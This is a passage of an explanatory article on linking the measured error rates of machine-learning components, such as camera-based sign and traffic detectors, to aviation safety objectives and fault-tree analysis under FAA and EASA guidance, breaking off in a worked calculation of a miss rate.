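# Linking machine-learning performance limits to system safety assessment in aviation

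## How aviation safety is assessed, and what a learned component changes

Aviation authorities approve an aircraft system only once its developer has shown that dangerous failures will be rare enough. The developer identifies what could go wrong for the aircraft and the people aboard, sets a limit on how often each such event may happen, and works down to the individual parts. Machine-learning engineers, by contrast, run a trained model, such as a neural network, on a set of test examples and count how often its output is wrong. If an aircraft relies on such a model for anything that affects safety, this count has to be connected to the limits on dangerous events, but regulators and engineers have not yet settled how.

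Consider a camera on an airliner and a neural network that detects No Entry signs as the aircraft taxis. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works with a system of this kind, which warns the crew when the aircraft comes close to a part of the airport it must not enter. Suppose the network detects 90% of the signs in its test images. Is the aircraft safe enough? Nobody can tell from that figure. If the missed 10% are stray single images they may hardly matter, because the system in Pai's example collects twelve results before it decides whether a sign is there. If they are all images of the same few signs, the ones with low sun behind them, then twelve chances are little better than one. It also matters how many such signs an aircraft passes on a flight, and what happens after a miss. (In Pai's example the pilots are watching for signs anyway, and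 the warning is there for the moment when their attention is elsewhere.)

### From a failure condition to a number

The conventional assessment begins with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list the functions of the aircraft and its systems and work out what would happen if each one stopped or went wrong. They are looking for failure conditions, which are states of the aircraft or system that adversely affect safety and that one or more failures cause or contribute to. Other industries call these hazards. For the sign detector, one failure condition is the loss of the warning without the crew knowing.

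The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects engineers to rely more on judgement than calculation at this stage. Under its guidance for large aeroplanes, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), they draw on service experience and consider functions both individually and together, because two losses that are each tolerable can be dangerous in combination. They also consider anything that would make the effect worse, such as bad weather, or milder, such as another system that still does the same job. They do this before the design exists in any detail and revise the assessment as the design develops.

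The assessment accounts for the pilots when it rates the severity of a failure. The FAA does not consider it feasible to put probabilities on crew errors, so the assessment does not multiply the chance that the detector misses a sign by the chance that the pilots miss it too. In Pai's example, the loss of the warning ranks as minor because the crew is the main safeguard against entering a closed area and the warning is only a backup. If nobody were watching for signs, the same detector with the same 90% figure could face a much tighter limit.

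Severity then sets the safety objective, the highest acceptable average probability of the failure condition. For large aeroplanes the FAA pairs them as follows.

| Severity | Typical effects | Highest acceptable average probability per flight hour (order of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | 10⁻³ |
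| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more crew workload, physical distress, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too burdened to do its tasks reliably, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

A failure condition with no effect on safety has no probability limit. "Average probability per flight hour" means the expected number of occurrences over the lives of all aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly. In practice, engineers take the probability for a typical flight and divide it by the length of that flight. This spreads a danger that exists only during taxiing over the whole flight, including cruise. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, a condition at the minor limit would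 occur about 3,000 times a year, and one at the catastrophic limit about once in 330 years.

The numbers are approximate. The FAA first attached them to the severity classes in 1982 to supplement engineering judgement, and still treats them as guidelines. A calculated result may exceed the limit by a factor of two for a major condition, or three for a hazardous or catastrophic one, and still count as "on the order of" the target. The developer need not calculate anything for minor conditions. In addition to the numerical limit, no single failure may be able to cause a catastrophic condition, however improbable that failure is.

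Safety targets differ for small aircraft, so anyone who quotes a target has to name the class of aircraft. The International Federation of Airworthiness notes that in the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) special condition for vertical take-off aircraft, the 10⁻⁹ rate applies specifically to catastrophic failures in the Enhanced category. ASTM (2024), a standards body, publishes a simplified assessment procedure in which "on the order of" means up to half an order of magnitude above the objective, or roughly a factor of three.

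Once an architecture has been proposed, engineers carry out a preliminary system safety assessment to trace how failures of the parts would cause each failure condition. They usually use a fault tree. The failure condition is at the top, and the events that lead to it are below, joined by OR if any one of them is enough and by AND if all of them must happen together. For rare events, an OR adds the probabilities and an AND multiplies them. Suppose a warning disappears when either its camera or its computer fails, and each fails with a probability of 10⁻⁴ per hour. The probability that the warning disappears in a given hour is then about 2 × 10⁻⁴. If the dangerous state requires two separate warnings of this kind to disappear within the same hour, its probability is about 4 × 10⁻⁸.

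That last step is valid only if the two failures are independent. The FAA treats any set of failures that the developer cannot show to be independent as a single failure.

Engineers also work through the tree from the top down, dividing the safety objective among the branches so that each part has a budget. There is no unique way to divide it. As Pai describes it, engineers combine the logic of the tree with rules of thumb, then add the budgets back up to confirm that the total stays within the objective. In the sign example, the objective is 10⁻³ per flight hour, and only part of it can be allocated to signs the detector misses, because cameras and computers can also fail.

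In final verification, once the system exists, engineers replace the budgets with evidence and check that the failure conditions still meet their objectives. They also check that teams developed each function and item with the rigour required by the severity of its failure. This check is separate from the assessment of probability.

### Why hardware gets a probability and software gets a level

Electronic parts break at random. Of two identical processors, one may last thirty years and the other three, and nobody can say in advance which is which, but the records of thousands of them yield a usable failure rate. (The rate is often not very precise, and existing guidance tells engineers to allow for that on the cautious side.)

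Software does not wear out. If code computes the wrong stopping distance at a particular speed, it has done so since delivery and will do so every time the aircraft reaches that speed. EASA's *Concept Paper Issue 2* (2024) sets out the conventional view, in which only hardware fails at random and engineers assign no reliability figure to software. When they compute the probability of a failure condition, they usually count only the reliability of a digital function's inputs and of the hardware that runs it. Pai adds that the leading software guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities.

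Software is instead assigned a development assurance level, a grade from A (the strictest) to E that sets how rigorously a team must write requirements, review designs and test. Engineers used to find mistakes by testing a system exhaustively, and they still can for simple systems. For complex ones, the FAA observes, exhaustive testing may be impossible because nobody can determine all the system's states, or impractical because it would take too many tests. Teams therefore follow a disciplined development process, which gives confidence that they have found and corrected their mistakes but does not indicate how many remain. The severity of a failure determines both the assurance level and the safety objective, so a function whose failure would be worse gets a stricter level and a lower permitted probability of failure.

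A trained neural network fits neither rule well. After training it is a fixed calculation that returns the same answer, right or wrong, each time it is given the same image, so it has no random breakdowns to measure as a processor does. In that respect it resembles software. But development assurance relies on a team that knows what the code should do in each situation and can correct any departure it finds. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* says that conventional techniques assume a designer can explain every aspect of the design, and that such explanations are not readily available for a system that learned its task. No engineer wrote the rule that turns pixels into "sign". The developers also know at release that the network will be wrong on some inputs, because they have counted its errors in testing. A team could carry out every prescribed activity faultlessly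 and still deliver a detector that misses too many signs.

The network is a fixed calculation with nothing random inside it, but it still has an error rate because its inputs are unpredictable. Nobody knows which sign the aircraft will pass next, from what angle, or in what light. If a certain share of those encounters produces images that the network gets wrong, it will make errors at a steady rate over many flights.

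This reasoning holds for a model that no longer changes. The FAA separates "learned" AI, which is static in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in operation, and expects to need different methods for the two. EASA's Issue 2 covers only models that the developer freezes before approval. EASA wants the risk from these models to be no higher than with an equivalent traditional system. It asks developers to relate measured performance to failure probabilities and to follow a planned process for data and training, which it calls learning assurance.

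### Model, component, system

An error rate means little unless one knows which part of the system it applies to. EASA divides an AI-based system into nested parts, and the sign detector shows why the nesting matters.

The innermost piece is the model, a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs using internal numbers set by training. In Pai's example it is a deep convolutional network, a type of neural network suited to images. EASA distinguishes the trained model from the inference model, which is the version engineers adapt to run on the onboard computer. Adapting the model can change its outputs, so a measurement made on the trained model may not hold for the inference model.

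The model is part of the learned component, which EASA calls an AI/ML constituent. This is a bounded collection of hardware and software that supports one function of a subsystem. It includes at least one item containing a model, and the ordinary processing before and after the model. In the example, pre-processing turns the camera's video into a sequence of images of the kind the network was trained on. Post-processing collects the results for twelve images and confirms a sign only if enough of them are detections.

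An AI-based subsystem has at least one learned component, and an AI-based system has at least one AI-based subsystem. The rest of the system may be conventional. In the example, a controller receives the confirmed detection and passes an alert to the aircraft's warning system. The controller contains no model, so existing methods cover it.

If the 90% is the share of single images in which the model detects the sign, the learned component as a whole may do much better or somewhat worse, depending on how many of the twelve results it needs for a confirmation and on whether the misses cluster. It is also not always obvious what belongs to the component. Pai includes the confirmation step, whereas the earlier study from which he took the example placed that step in the controller and in effect treated the detector alone as the component. A safety budget for "the component" would therefore have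 covered the confirmation step in Pai's analysis but not in the earlier study.

The boundary of the system can also differ between domains. For airborne equipment, a system is a combination of items that together perform a function. In air traffic management, the European regulation that EASA cites defines a *functional* system, which includes people and procedures as well as equipment.

### Conditions of use and the errors that occur in them

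The operational domain is the set of conditions in which the whole system is meant to work. Aviation has always recorded such conditions, but EASA considers the usual records too informal for machine learning. For the sign detector, the operational domain might be taxiing at civil airports, by day or night, in any weather in which the aircraft may operate.

These conditions are too coarse to guide the collection of training images, so the operational design domain restates them at the level of the learned component. It lists parameters such as the distance to the sign, the height of the sun and the dirt on the lens. For each parameter, it gives the range the component must handle and how often each value occurs. It also records dependencies between parameters (for example, a high sun does not occur with darkness). Developers use it to decide what data to gather, and later to check whether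 the inputs in service still resemble those data.

Such a list is only as good as the choice of parameters. EASA uses the term *novelty* for data that lie inside the domain as written but would have fallen outside it if the developers had thought of one more parameter. For example, if nobody included snow on the face of the sign as a parameter, a sign half covered in snow, at an ordinary distance and in ordinary light, would pass every check even though the training data contain nothing like it.

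The generalisation error is a model's expected error on inputs drawn from the conditions of use. For a model whose answers are simply right or wrong, one can write it as a sum, in the manner of Pai:

generalisation error = Σ Pr(x) · 1[ f(x) ≠ g(x) ]

Here x is an input, Pr(x) is the probability of meeting it in use, f(x) is the model's answer and g(x) is the correct one. The bracket equals 1 if f(x) and g(x) differ and 0 if they agree, so the sum is the total probability of the inputs on which the model is wrong.

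A hypothetical example shows how the weighting affects the error rate. Suppose 90% of signs appear in dry conditions, where the model misses 5% of them, and 10% appear in rain, where it misses 55%. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.10, which matches the 90% detector from the beginning. If the same model is used where half the taxiing happens in rain, its error rate rises to 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.30. The error rate depends on both the model and the conditions, so the operational design domain has to state how often each condition occurs as well as which conditions are possible.

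No one can compute the generalisation error exactly, because that would require every possible input and its correct answer. Developers can estimate it from test data or put a bound on it that holds with a stated probability. The generalisation gap is the difference between the generalisation error and the error on the training data. A large gap means the model fits its training examples much better than it handles new ones.

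A learned component has a performance limitation when it works as built and still gives a wrong or inadequate output. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers a similar idea. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the standard as a complement to the older analysis of faults, dealing with the risks that arise when a system operates as intended but meets a situation beyond its capabilities.

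A detector can miss a sign because of a hardware fault, a coding error or a performance limitation. An example of a hardware fault is a failed memory chip that corrupts the image. The detector worked before the chip failed, a new chip will fix it, and other aircraft of the type are unaffected. A coding error is a departure from the specification, such as swapping two colour channels in the pre-processing so that red signs reach the network as blue ones. The error has been in every copy since delivery, and a correction removes it from all of them. With a performance limitation, the hardware works and the code does what was specified, but the network returns "no sign" for a sign in half shadow, for example. New hardware changes nothing, and there is no faulty line of code to correct. More training on shadowed signs might help, but it produces a different model, which may fail on images that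 the old one got right.

Such a miss does not fit easily into the established vocabulary. EASA defines a failure as an occurrence after which a part can *no longer* function as intended, but the network would have missed the half-shadowed sign on its first day in service too. A development error is a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. Having too few shadowed signs in the training data is sometimes such a mistake, but EASA's account of uncertainty suggests that not every miss can be explained this way. Some uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, such as data that fail to cover the operational design domain, and more data will reduce it. Randomness in the data, such as sensor noise, also causes uncertainty, and some of that will remain whatever the developers do.

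### Who sets the rules

EASA sets the rules in the European Union, and the FAA sets them in the United States. As of the latest published news, from September 2026, neither agency had binding requirements in force specifically for learned components on aircraft. Developers work with the existing rules and guidance.

The most complete finished guidance is EASA's Concept Paper Issue 2, published in March 2024, which the agency presents as provisional. It covers systems that assist a human user or work with one. For now, EASA will accept learned components based on supervised learning (training on examples with known answers) only if they contain no items at development assurance level A or B, which keeps them out of the most critical roles. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 for comment until 12 August. The new issue adds techniques including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns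 by trial and error, and extends to advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent.

Binding rules are to follow through rulemaking task RMT.0742. When EASA published Issue 2, it explained that this task will turn the guidance into generic rules and accepted ways to comply with them. EASA published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 and Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 (EASA, 2026). According to EASA, NPA 2025-07 contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the Artificial Intelligence Act, the EU's general law on AI.

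Unmanned Airspace reported at the outset that a second proposal, due in 2026, would incorporate the general framework into the regulations for individual aviation domains. That proposal had not yet appeared when AVweb reported from EASA's AI conference in September 2026. Comments on the first proposal had closed in March, and EASA had not yet published its responses.

The FAA has made less progress towards rules. The Air Current reported that it released the first version of its roadmap on 24 July 2024. The 31 pages set out principles and plans but no requirements for developers to meet. The FAA wants to keep existing safety requirements wherever they prove adequate, to begin with lower-risk applications, and to treat AI as a tool whose designer remains responsible for it. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final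 report on US research that ran from September 2021 to September 2024, also starts from uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. Industry groups are writing their own consensus standard, which Pai described in 2025 as unfinished.

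## The case for treating model error as a probability of failure

The argument for putting a fixed model's error rate into the fault tree starts from a short piece of arithmetic.

Let W be the set of inputs that the model gets wrong. The model fails on a given occasion exactly when the input is in W, so its failure probability is the total probability of those inputs:

P(failure) = Σ Pr(x), summed over the inputs in W

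The generalisation error, in its general form, is an expected loss. The loss L(x) is a number for how bad the model's answer to x is, and each input counts in proportion to its probability:

generalisation error = Σ Pr(x) · L(x), summed over all inputs

If every mistake counts as 1 and every correct answer as 0, each input in W adds Pr(x) to this sum and the others add nothing. The generalisation error then equals the failure probability.

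The proof holds even if the model is deterministic, because all the randomness is in Pr(x), the chance of meeting each input. For a digital camera, the sum over inputs is exact because the camera can produce only a finite number of different images, although there are far too many to write out (a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 separate values). The proof assumes that every mistake counts as 1. Engineers often train a model with a different loss, such as the squared error or a penalty that makes one missed sign as bad as ten false ones. The expected loss then helps them choose between models, but it can exceed 1, so it cannot be used as a probability in a fault tree.

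The result is a probability per input, while safety objectives apply per flight hour. To convert one to the other, engineers also need to know how often an aircraft encounters the relevant situation, which depends on the operation rather than the model.

### Why a model could have a number when software does not

Conventional software with a coding error also gets a fixed set of inputs wrong, so the same arithmetic applies to it. However, Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, see no practical way to determine a failure probability for new software. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 describes a statistical method, but it relies on a record of earlier operation with exactly the same software. By contrast, the developers of a learned classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) already have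 to collect many inputs with known answers. They can keep some back and estimate the probability of failure by counting the errors on them before the system flies.

Kaindl and Kramer build a procedure on this, for safety-critical systems in general. The developers train the classifier, measure its errors in controlled experiments, and calculate an upper bound on its true error. If the bound is too high, they add training data and start again. The bounds they have in mind take this form and hold with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

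true error ≤ measured error + f(H, D, δ)

Here H is the range of models that training could have produced, D is the training data, and f is a margin for inputs that are not in D. Safety engineers use the bound in the analysis of each hazard to which the classifier contributes, add the probability that the computer running it fails, and compare the result with the tolerable hazard rate, the equivalent of aviation's safety objective. They use the bound instead of the measured error because it is more conservative.

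A model's error rate can change with its surroundings. Kaindl and Kramer suspect that engineers can treat this as they treat temperature for electronic parts, which fail at one rate when cool and at another when hot. A processor still has a failure rate, but that rate has to come with a statement of the conditions under which it holds. For a model, the operational design domain could provide that statement.

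Their paper sets out a vision, contains no experiment, and acknowledges two weaknesses. The bounds available for deep networks in 2020 were orders of magnitude above the measured errors. The bounds also assume that the training data have the same mix of cases as the conditions of use, and each round of the procedure weakens that assumption a little if developers add hand-picked difficult cases to the data.

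### A traffic detector and its failure conditions

EASA had by then begun to work on the same idea with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops autonomous flight software. Their first joint project, which ended in March 2020, examined how a guarantee about a network's average error could enter a safety assessment, using a camera-based landing aid as its example. The second ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and used a system that detects other aircraft on camera. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) is the public account of the second project. EASA drew on both projects for the guidance it was developing in parallel.

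In the traffic detector, a neural network draws boxes around possible aircraft in each image and gives each box a confidence score. A conventional tracking algorithm then joins the boxes from successive images into tracks. The project team assessed two uses of the system, advising a pilot and serving a fully autonomous aircraft. The team identified the following main failure conditions for these uses, where "threat" means another aircraft on a collision course.

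| Failure condition | Advising a pilot | Autonomous aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Detection lost, with a warning, no threat | Minor | Minor |
| Detection lost, with a warning, threat present | Minor | Hazardous |
| Detection lost, no warning, no threat | Major | Hazardous |
| Detection lost, no warning, threat present | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Wrong information, unnoticed, no threat | Major | Catastrophic |
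| Wrong information, unnoticed, threat present | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

The same network could make the same mistakes with or without a pilot, but on the scale for large aeroplanes, removing the pilot would tighten the limit for an unannounced loss with a threat present from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The team rated an unannounced loss on an autonomous aircraft as hazardous even with no other aircraft nearby, because only one outside event would then be needed to cause a catastrophe.

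The milder ratings in the pilot's column depend on Cima and colleagues' stated assumption that the crew will look out for traffic as carefully as they would without the system. If pilots come to rely on the detector, the ratings are too lenient and every allowable error rate derived from them is too high. The team did not count air traffic control as a safeguard, which may not be available to notice a converging aircraft.

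The assessment also covers false alerts. The system should stop issuing alerts below 300 feet, where traffic on the ground could trigger them. The team rated a failure to do so as major because it would distract the crew during take-off or landing.

Cima and colleagues connect the network to these conditions by treating it as a sensor. Radars and gyroscopes are also noisy, and engineers have long built dependable systems around them by filtering and combining their readings. In place of a sensor's stated accuracy, the network has a guarantee that its average error in use stays below the error measured in development plus a margin, which shrinks towards zero as the data set grows.

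The public version omits the fault tree and the assurance levels for confidentiality. Outsiders can therefore check the severities and the form of the guarantee, but not the calculation that connects them. Daedalean had partnered with Honeywell Aerospace and Avidyne to bring machine-learning avionics to market, but the project did not grant approval, and Daedalean's contract with EASA rules out treating the findings as a promise of certification.

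### From error counts to failure modes

A fault tree needs a probability for each way of failing, but an overall error rate combines them. For a detector that answers yes or no, a confusion matrix separates them by tabulating the model's answers against the correct ones.

Take a traffic detector with invented figures. It finds 95% of the aircraft that appear in its images, and it reports an aircraft in 1% of the images that contain none. In service, one image in a thousand contains an aircraft. A million images would then divide up like this:

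| | Aircraft in the image | No aircraft in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Model reports an aircraft | 950 | 9,990 (false alerts) |
| Model reports nothing | 50 (missed aircraft) | 989,010 |

The model is wrong 10,040 times in a million, so its generalisation error is about 1%. That figure describes the false alerts quite well but gives almost no information about the misses, which make up half a per cent of the mistakes. A model that never reported anything would be wrong only 1,000 times in a million, so its error would be about ten times lower even though it would miss every case it was meant to report.

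The first column applies to the loss of detection with a threat present. The model misses the aircraft in 50 of the 1,000 images that contain one, so the probability of a miss, given that an aircraft is there, is 5%. This is one minus the recall, the share of real targets that the model finds. In the fault tree, it goes under an AND gate together with the chance that another aircraft is on a collision course. The second column gives the probability of a false alert, which is 9,990 out of 999,000 empty images, or 1%, and belongs in a different branch under a different failure condition.

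Developers also like to quote precision, the share of the model's reports that are correct, which can be badly misleading here. Suppose they test the same detector on 1,000 images with an aircraft and 1,000 without. It finds 950 aircraft and raises 10 false alerts, so its precision is 950/960, or 99%. In service, where only one image in a thousand contains an aircraft, its precision is 950/10,940, or under 9%. The model is the same, but there are far more empty images in which it can raise a false alert. Recall and the false-alert rate do not depend on how common aircraft are, provided the aircraft and the empty scenes in the test resemble the real ones, so they are usually a better starting point for a safety assessment. Precision still matters for the crew, who may start to ignore a system if about eleven in twelve of its alerts are false.

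Many classifiers attach a confidence score to each answer, from which a probability of failure could be estimated. Kaindl and Kramer wanted to use these scores alongside the measured errors. The scores are usable only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are wrong. Cima and colleagues note that researchers found neural networks well calibrated in 2005, but that this no longer held for the larger networks and newer training methods of the following decade. Developers can correct the scores after training, for instance by rescaling them on separate data, and should in any case check them before using them in a filter or a safety argument.

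### When the output is a quantity

Regression models estimate a quantity instead of choosing a category. Their estimates are almost never exactly right, so counting every deviation as a failure would give a failure probability close to 1. The assessment therefore first has to establish at what size an error becomes dangerous.

Suppose a model estimates the bearing of another aircraft, and the pilot can find the aircraft by eye if the estimate is within 8 degrees of the true bearing. Two hypothetical models show that the usual metrics can fail to reflect how often the error exceeds that limit.

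| Model | Average size of error | Root-mean-square error | Share of errors above 8° |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 2° off | 2° | 2° | 0% |
| B: exact in 99% of images, 20° off in the rest | 0.2° | 2° | 1% |

B's average error is a tenth of A's, and the two have the same root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error), but only B ever directs the pilot to look in the wrong part of the sky.

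An engineer who knew only the root-mean-square error could try to estimate the probability of an error above 8 degrees from it. If the errors followed a bell curve centred on zero, about 0.006% of them would exceed 8 degrees, which is some 160 times too low for model B. Chebyshev's inequality holds for any distribution and gives an upper bound of (2/8)², or 6.25%. That bound is safe for both models, but perhaps too high to be useful. It is simpler to fix the tolerance first and count the test errors that exceed it. Each of those counts as 1 and every other error as 0, and the proof above applies unchanged.

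The direction of an error can matter as much as its size. If a model overestimates the distance to another aircraft, the warning comes late, whereas if it underestimates the distance, the crew get an unnecessary alert. These failure modes differ in severity, so each should have its own tolerance and probability.

### EASA's procedure

EASA's Concept Paper Issue 2 sets out nine steps for getting from such metrics to safety requirements. EASA offers them as an example that developers may follow when the safety assessment has to be quantitative.

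The developer first describes the model's exact inputs and outputs, and the conventional processing before and after it. The developer then lists the ways the learned component can fail and how each failure can be detected. For the traffic detector, these failures would include missing an aircraft, raising a false alert and giving the wrong bearing. After making this list, the developer chooses metrics and makes a first estimate of the values they must reach to meet the safety objectives. The order matters because metrics suited to training or comparing models may not correspond to any of the listed failures. EASA wants metrics from which the developer can obtain a probability for each relevant failure mode.

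The fourth step turns the metrics into those probabilities, and EASA requires the estimates to be conservative. The developer measures performance on the trained model and again on the version adapted for the onboard computer, and feeds the results back into the safety assessment.

In the fifth and sixth steps, the developer adds a margin for the generalisation gap and recalculates. If the detector missed 3% of aircraft in its training data, and the developer can show that the gap is no more than two percentage points, the assessment should use 5%. Sometimes the developer can only prove an upper bound on the gap that is too high for any model to meet the target. EASA then suggests either constraining the training so that a tighter bound holds or changing the system around the model. It expected MLEAP, its research project on machine-learning approval, to refine this part of the method.

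The seventh step accounts for post-processing, which can change error rates greatly. Suppose the traffic detector confirms an aircraft only if the model reports it in at least two of three successive images. With a miss rate of 5% per image and independent errors, the chance of missing the aircraft is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. The false-alert rate falls by a larger factor, from 1% to about 0.03%.

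But the errors may well not be independent. Cima and colleagues distinguish two situations. In one, the model fails because of an incidental detail in a single image. Changing one pixel might have been enough to get the right answer, and the next image is no more likely than usual to go wrong. In the other, the aircraft is in operating conditions where the task is harder or the training data were sparse, so a miss in one image makes a miss in the next more likely. Suppose the model misses 4% of aircraft in every image, because of the kind of aircraft they are, and the remaining misses are independent. The miss rate per image can still be 5%, but the two-out-of-three rule now reduces it only to about 4%.

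To address this kind of weakness, EASA's eighth step has the developer look for conditions in which errors are unusually frequent and find a remedy, which may be a change to the architecture or a limit on use. The sign detector, for example, did badly in rain. If the developer forbids its use in rain, its miss rate falls from 10% to 5% without any change to the model. A developer who looked only at the overall rate would have no reason to consider this restriction.

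In the ninth step, the developer derives the safety requirements from the earlier steps, and later verifies that the finished system meets them. EASA advises particular care with duplicated functions. Two detectors that each miss 5% of aircraft would together miss only 0.25% if their errors were independent, but two networks trained on similar images may miss the same aircraft. The developer has to check that the errors are independent before multiplying the miss rates.

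These probabilities hold only inside the operational design domain, so the system also needs a way to handle inputs from outside it. They also depend on the mix of conditions in service, so EASA's procedure continues after approval. The developer has to define which data to record in operation, and set target values and evaluation periods in advance, to check that the design assumptions still hold.

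### What EASA has proposed since

NPA 2025-07, the first formal proposal for binding rules, requires a comprehensive risk assessment before anyone applies to use AI in aviation. The regulatory affairs team of the training company CAE, quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, says this assessment must consider both traditional failure modes and new hazards specific to AI. Including traditional failure modes keeps the established method in place. The proposal also retains a limit, at least initially, on how critical an AI system may be, and it bars models that keep learning from being used in safety-related roles. The proof above would not cover those models, because the set of inputs they get wrong keeps changing.

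The most specific account of a change in Proposed Issue 03, the June 2026 draft of the concept paper, comes from *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post about the draft's opening chapters. It describes a new idea called net safety benefit. If a developer demonstrates that a system makes operations safer overall, the system's required assurance level could be lowered by one, though never for the most catastrophic failure conditions or below a set floor. In Issue 2, EASA had ruled out any such reduction for items inside a learned component. As the post describes it, the reduction applies only to the rigour of development, so the model would still have to achieve the same error rate. The post also mentions "shadow operations", in which a system runs to gather real-world data. This data could help developers better estimate how often each condition occurs, the part of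 the calculation they know least about.

In September 2026, EASA still wanted AI assurance to include a clear link to the safety assessment. Its paper for the civil aviation authorities of Asia and the Pacific suggested that they ask each applicant how the validation evidence connects to that assessment.

### Can a margin cover the uncertainty?

EASA acknowledges in a footnote to its procedure that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging and needs further investigation. A miss rate measured on a few thousand images is much less certain than it sounds when expressed as 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

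EASA argues that aviation engineers already use imprecise failure rates for hardware and err on the side of caution to allow for the uncertainty. It sees no reason to treat learned components differently, and notes that air traffic service providers must also account for uncertainty when they compare risks with their safety criteria.

Some doubts about treating model error as a probability of failure concern how accurately the error is measured. If the test set is small or some labels are wrong, the developer can estimate how far off the miss rate might be and use the pessimistic end of the range. The safety objective is itself an average over all flights of all aircraft of the type, which weakens EASA's warning that these error rates are averages. A detector that does badly at one airport in the late afternoon can still meet the objective, as can a conventional system that fails more often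 on some flights than on others.

The answer is weaker when the conditions are uncertain. More frequent rain alone tripled the sign detector's miss rate, so a developer who had allowed a threefold margin would have none left. Hardware parts also fail sooner in a hot equipment bay than in a cool one, but engineers know that temperature matters and can measure it. For images, nobody has a complete list of the conditions that affect the error rate, and no margin on the measured rate can make up for a condition that nobody thought to include.

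EASA's procedure requires developers to account numerically for uncertainty from randomness in the data in the safety assessment, and assigns uncertainty from missing knowledge to learning assurance. So even in this version of the argument, the reliability of the probability in the fault tree depends on the quality of the development work behind it.

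## Worked example of deriving a detection rate from a safety target

EASA's procedure has developers choose metrics that match the ways a learned component can fail, and estimate the values those metrics must reach, but it does not show how to calculate the values. Pai tries to show how, using the sign detector from an aircraft emergency braking system. *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) had already assessed the safety of that system. Parts of Pai's work have informed the joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE in the United States. The committee's standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is planned for the end of 2026, according to ELISA's slides *AI-based Tooling* (2026).

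### From the camera to the crew

A forward-facing camera sends video to the learned component, which confirms a No Entry sign if it detects the sign in enough of twelve successive images. The detections need not be consecutive. The emergency braking controller then sends an alert to the flight warning system, which warns the crew. The controller can also apply the brakes itself, but Pai analyses only the alert.

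The number twelve comes from the time available. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, and the system has to start recognising a sign from 85 metres away. A pilot who takes 3 seconds to react covers 46 metres before braking, then needs another 20 metres to stop at a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for the network to produce its twelve results, so it must process roughly ten images a second.

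The alert protects against the aircraft entering a prohibited area, such as a taxiway reserved for traffic in the other direction, or running onto a surface not meant for aircraft, such as a road that crosses its path. In both cases the pilot is the main safeguard and the alert is only a backup, so Dmitriev and colleagues rated its failure as minor, with a limit of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour.

They listed two failure conditions with this rating: loss of the alert without the crew knowing, and malfunction of the alert. They defined a malfunction only as an alert that sounds when it should not, and put missed signs under loss of the alert in the fault tree. Pai considers this a mistake, because the alert can be missing while the braking system and the flight warning system are both switched on and working, if the network fails to recognise a sign. Pai's revised tree treats that case as a malfunction,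 so a malfunction is either an unneeded alert or the absence of a needed one. The two cannot happen at once.

The revised tree has branches below the malfunction for the flight warning system, the controller, the learned component and random hardware failures. Following normal practice, it has no branch for coding errors in the conventional software. It departs from that practice by giving the learned component its own probability. Pai argues that this is justified because a fixed model gives wrong answers at a steady long-run rate, which can serve as a failure probability.

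The correction does not change the numbers, because both failure conditions are minor and Pai keeps the earlier budgets. But missed signs and false confirmations now share the learned component's budget, which affects the choice of confirmation threshold.

### Following the target down

Getting from a limit per flight hour to a miss rate per image takes several steps, and the unit changes along the way.

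| What the limit applies to | Highest acceptable probability | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction of the alert, from any cause | 1 in 1,000 | flight hour |
| The same, over an average flight of 4 hours | 4 in 1,000 | flight |
| Share allocated to missed signs | 4 in 10,000 | flight |
| The same, with an average of 2 signs per flight | 2 in 10,000 | sign encounter |

Missed signs thus receive a tenth of the total, leaving the rest for the other branches of the tree. Pai labels the last figure "per flight" or "per taxi operation", but dividing by the number of signs makes it a probability per sign. The difference is harmless here because the miss rate Pai eventually chooses would meet a target half as large.

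The average flight time and number of signs per flight may differ between operators. If an airline flies one-hour sectors and still passes two signs on each, a tenth of the hourly limit is 1 in 10,000 per flight, or 5 in 100,000 per sign, which is four times stricter than Pai's figure. The limit is stricter, even with the same aircraft and network, because the same amount of taxiing is spread over fewer flight hours.

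### From the target to a miss rate

Let p be the probability that the network misses the sign in a single image. If the post-processing needs at least 6 detections out of 12, it fails to confirm the sign when 7 or more of the images are misses. Pai assumes that the twelve results are independent and that p is the same for all of them. The number of misses then follows a binomial distribution, the same one that describes the number of heads in twelve tosses of a biased coin:

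P(no confirmation) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 7 to 12

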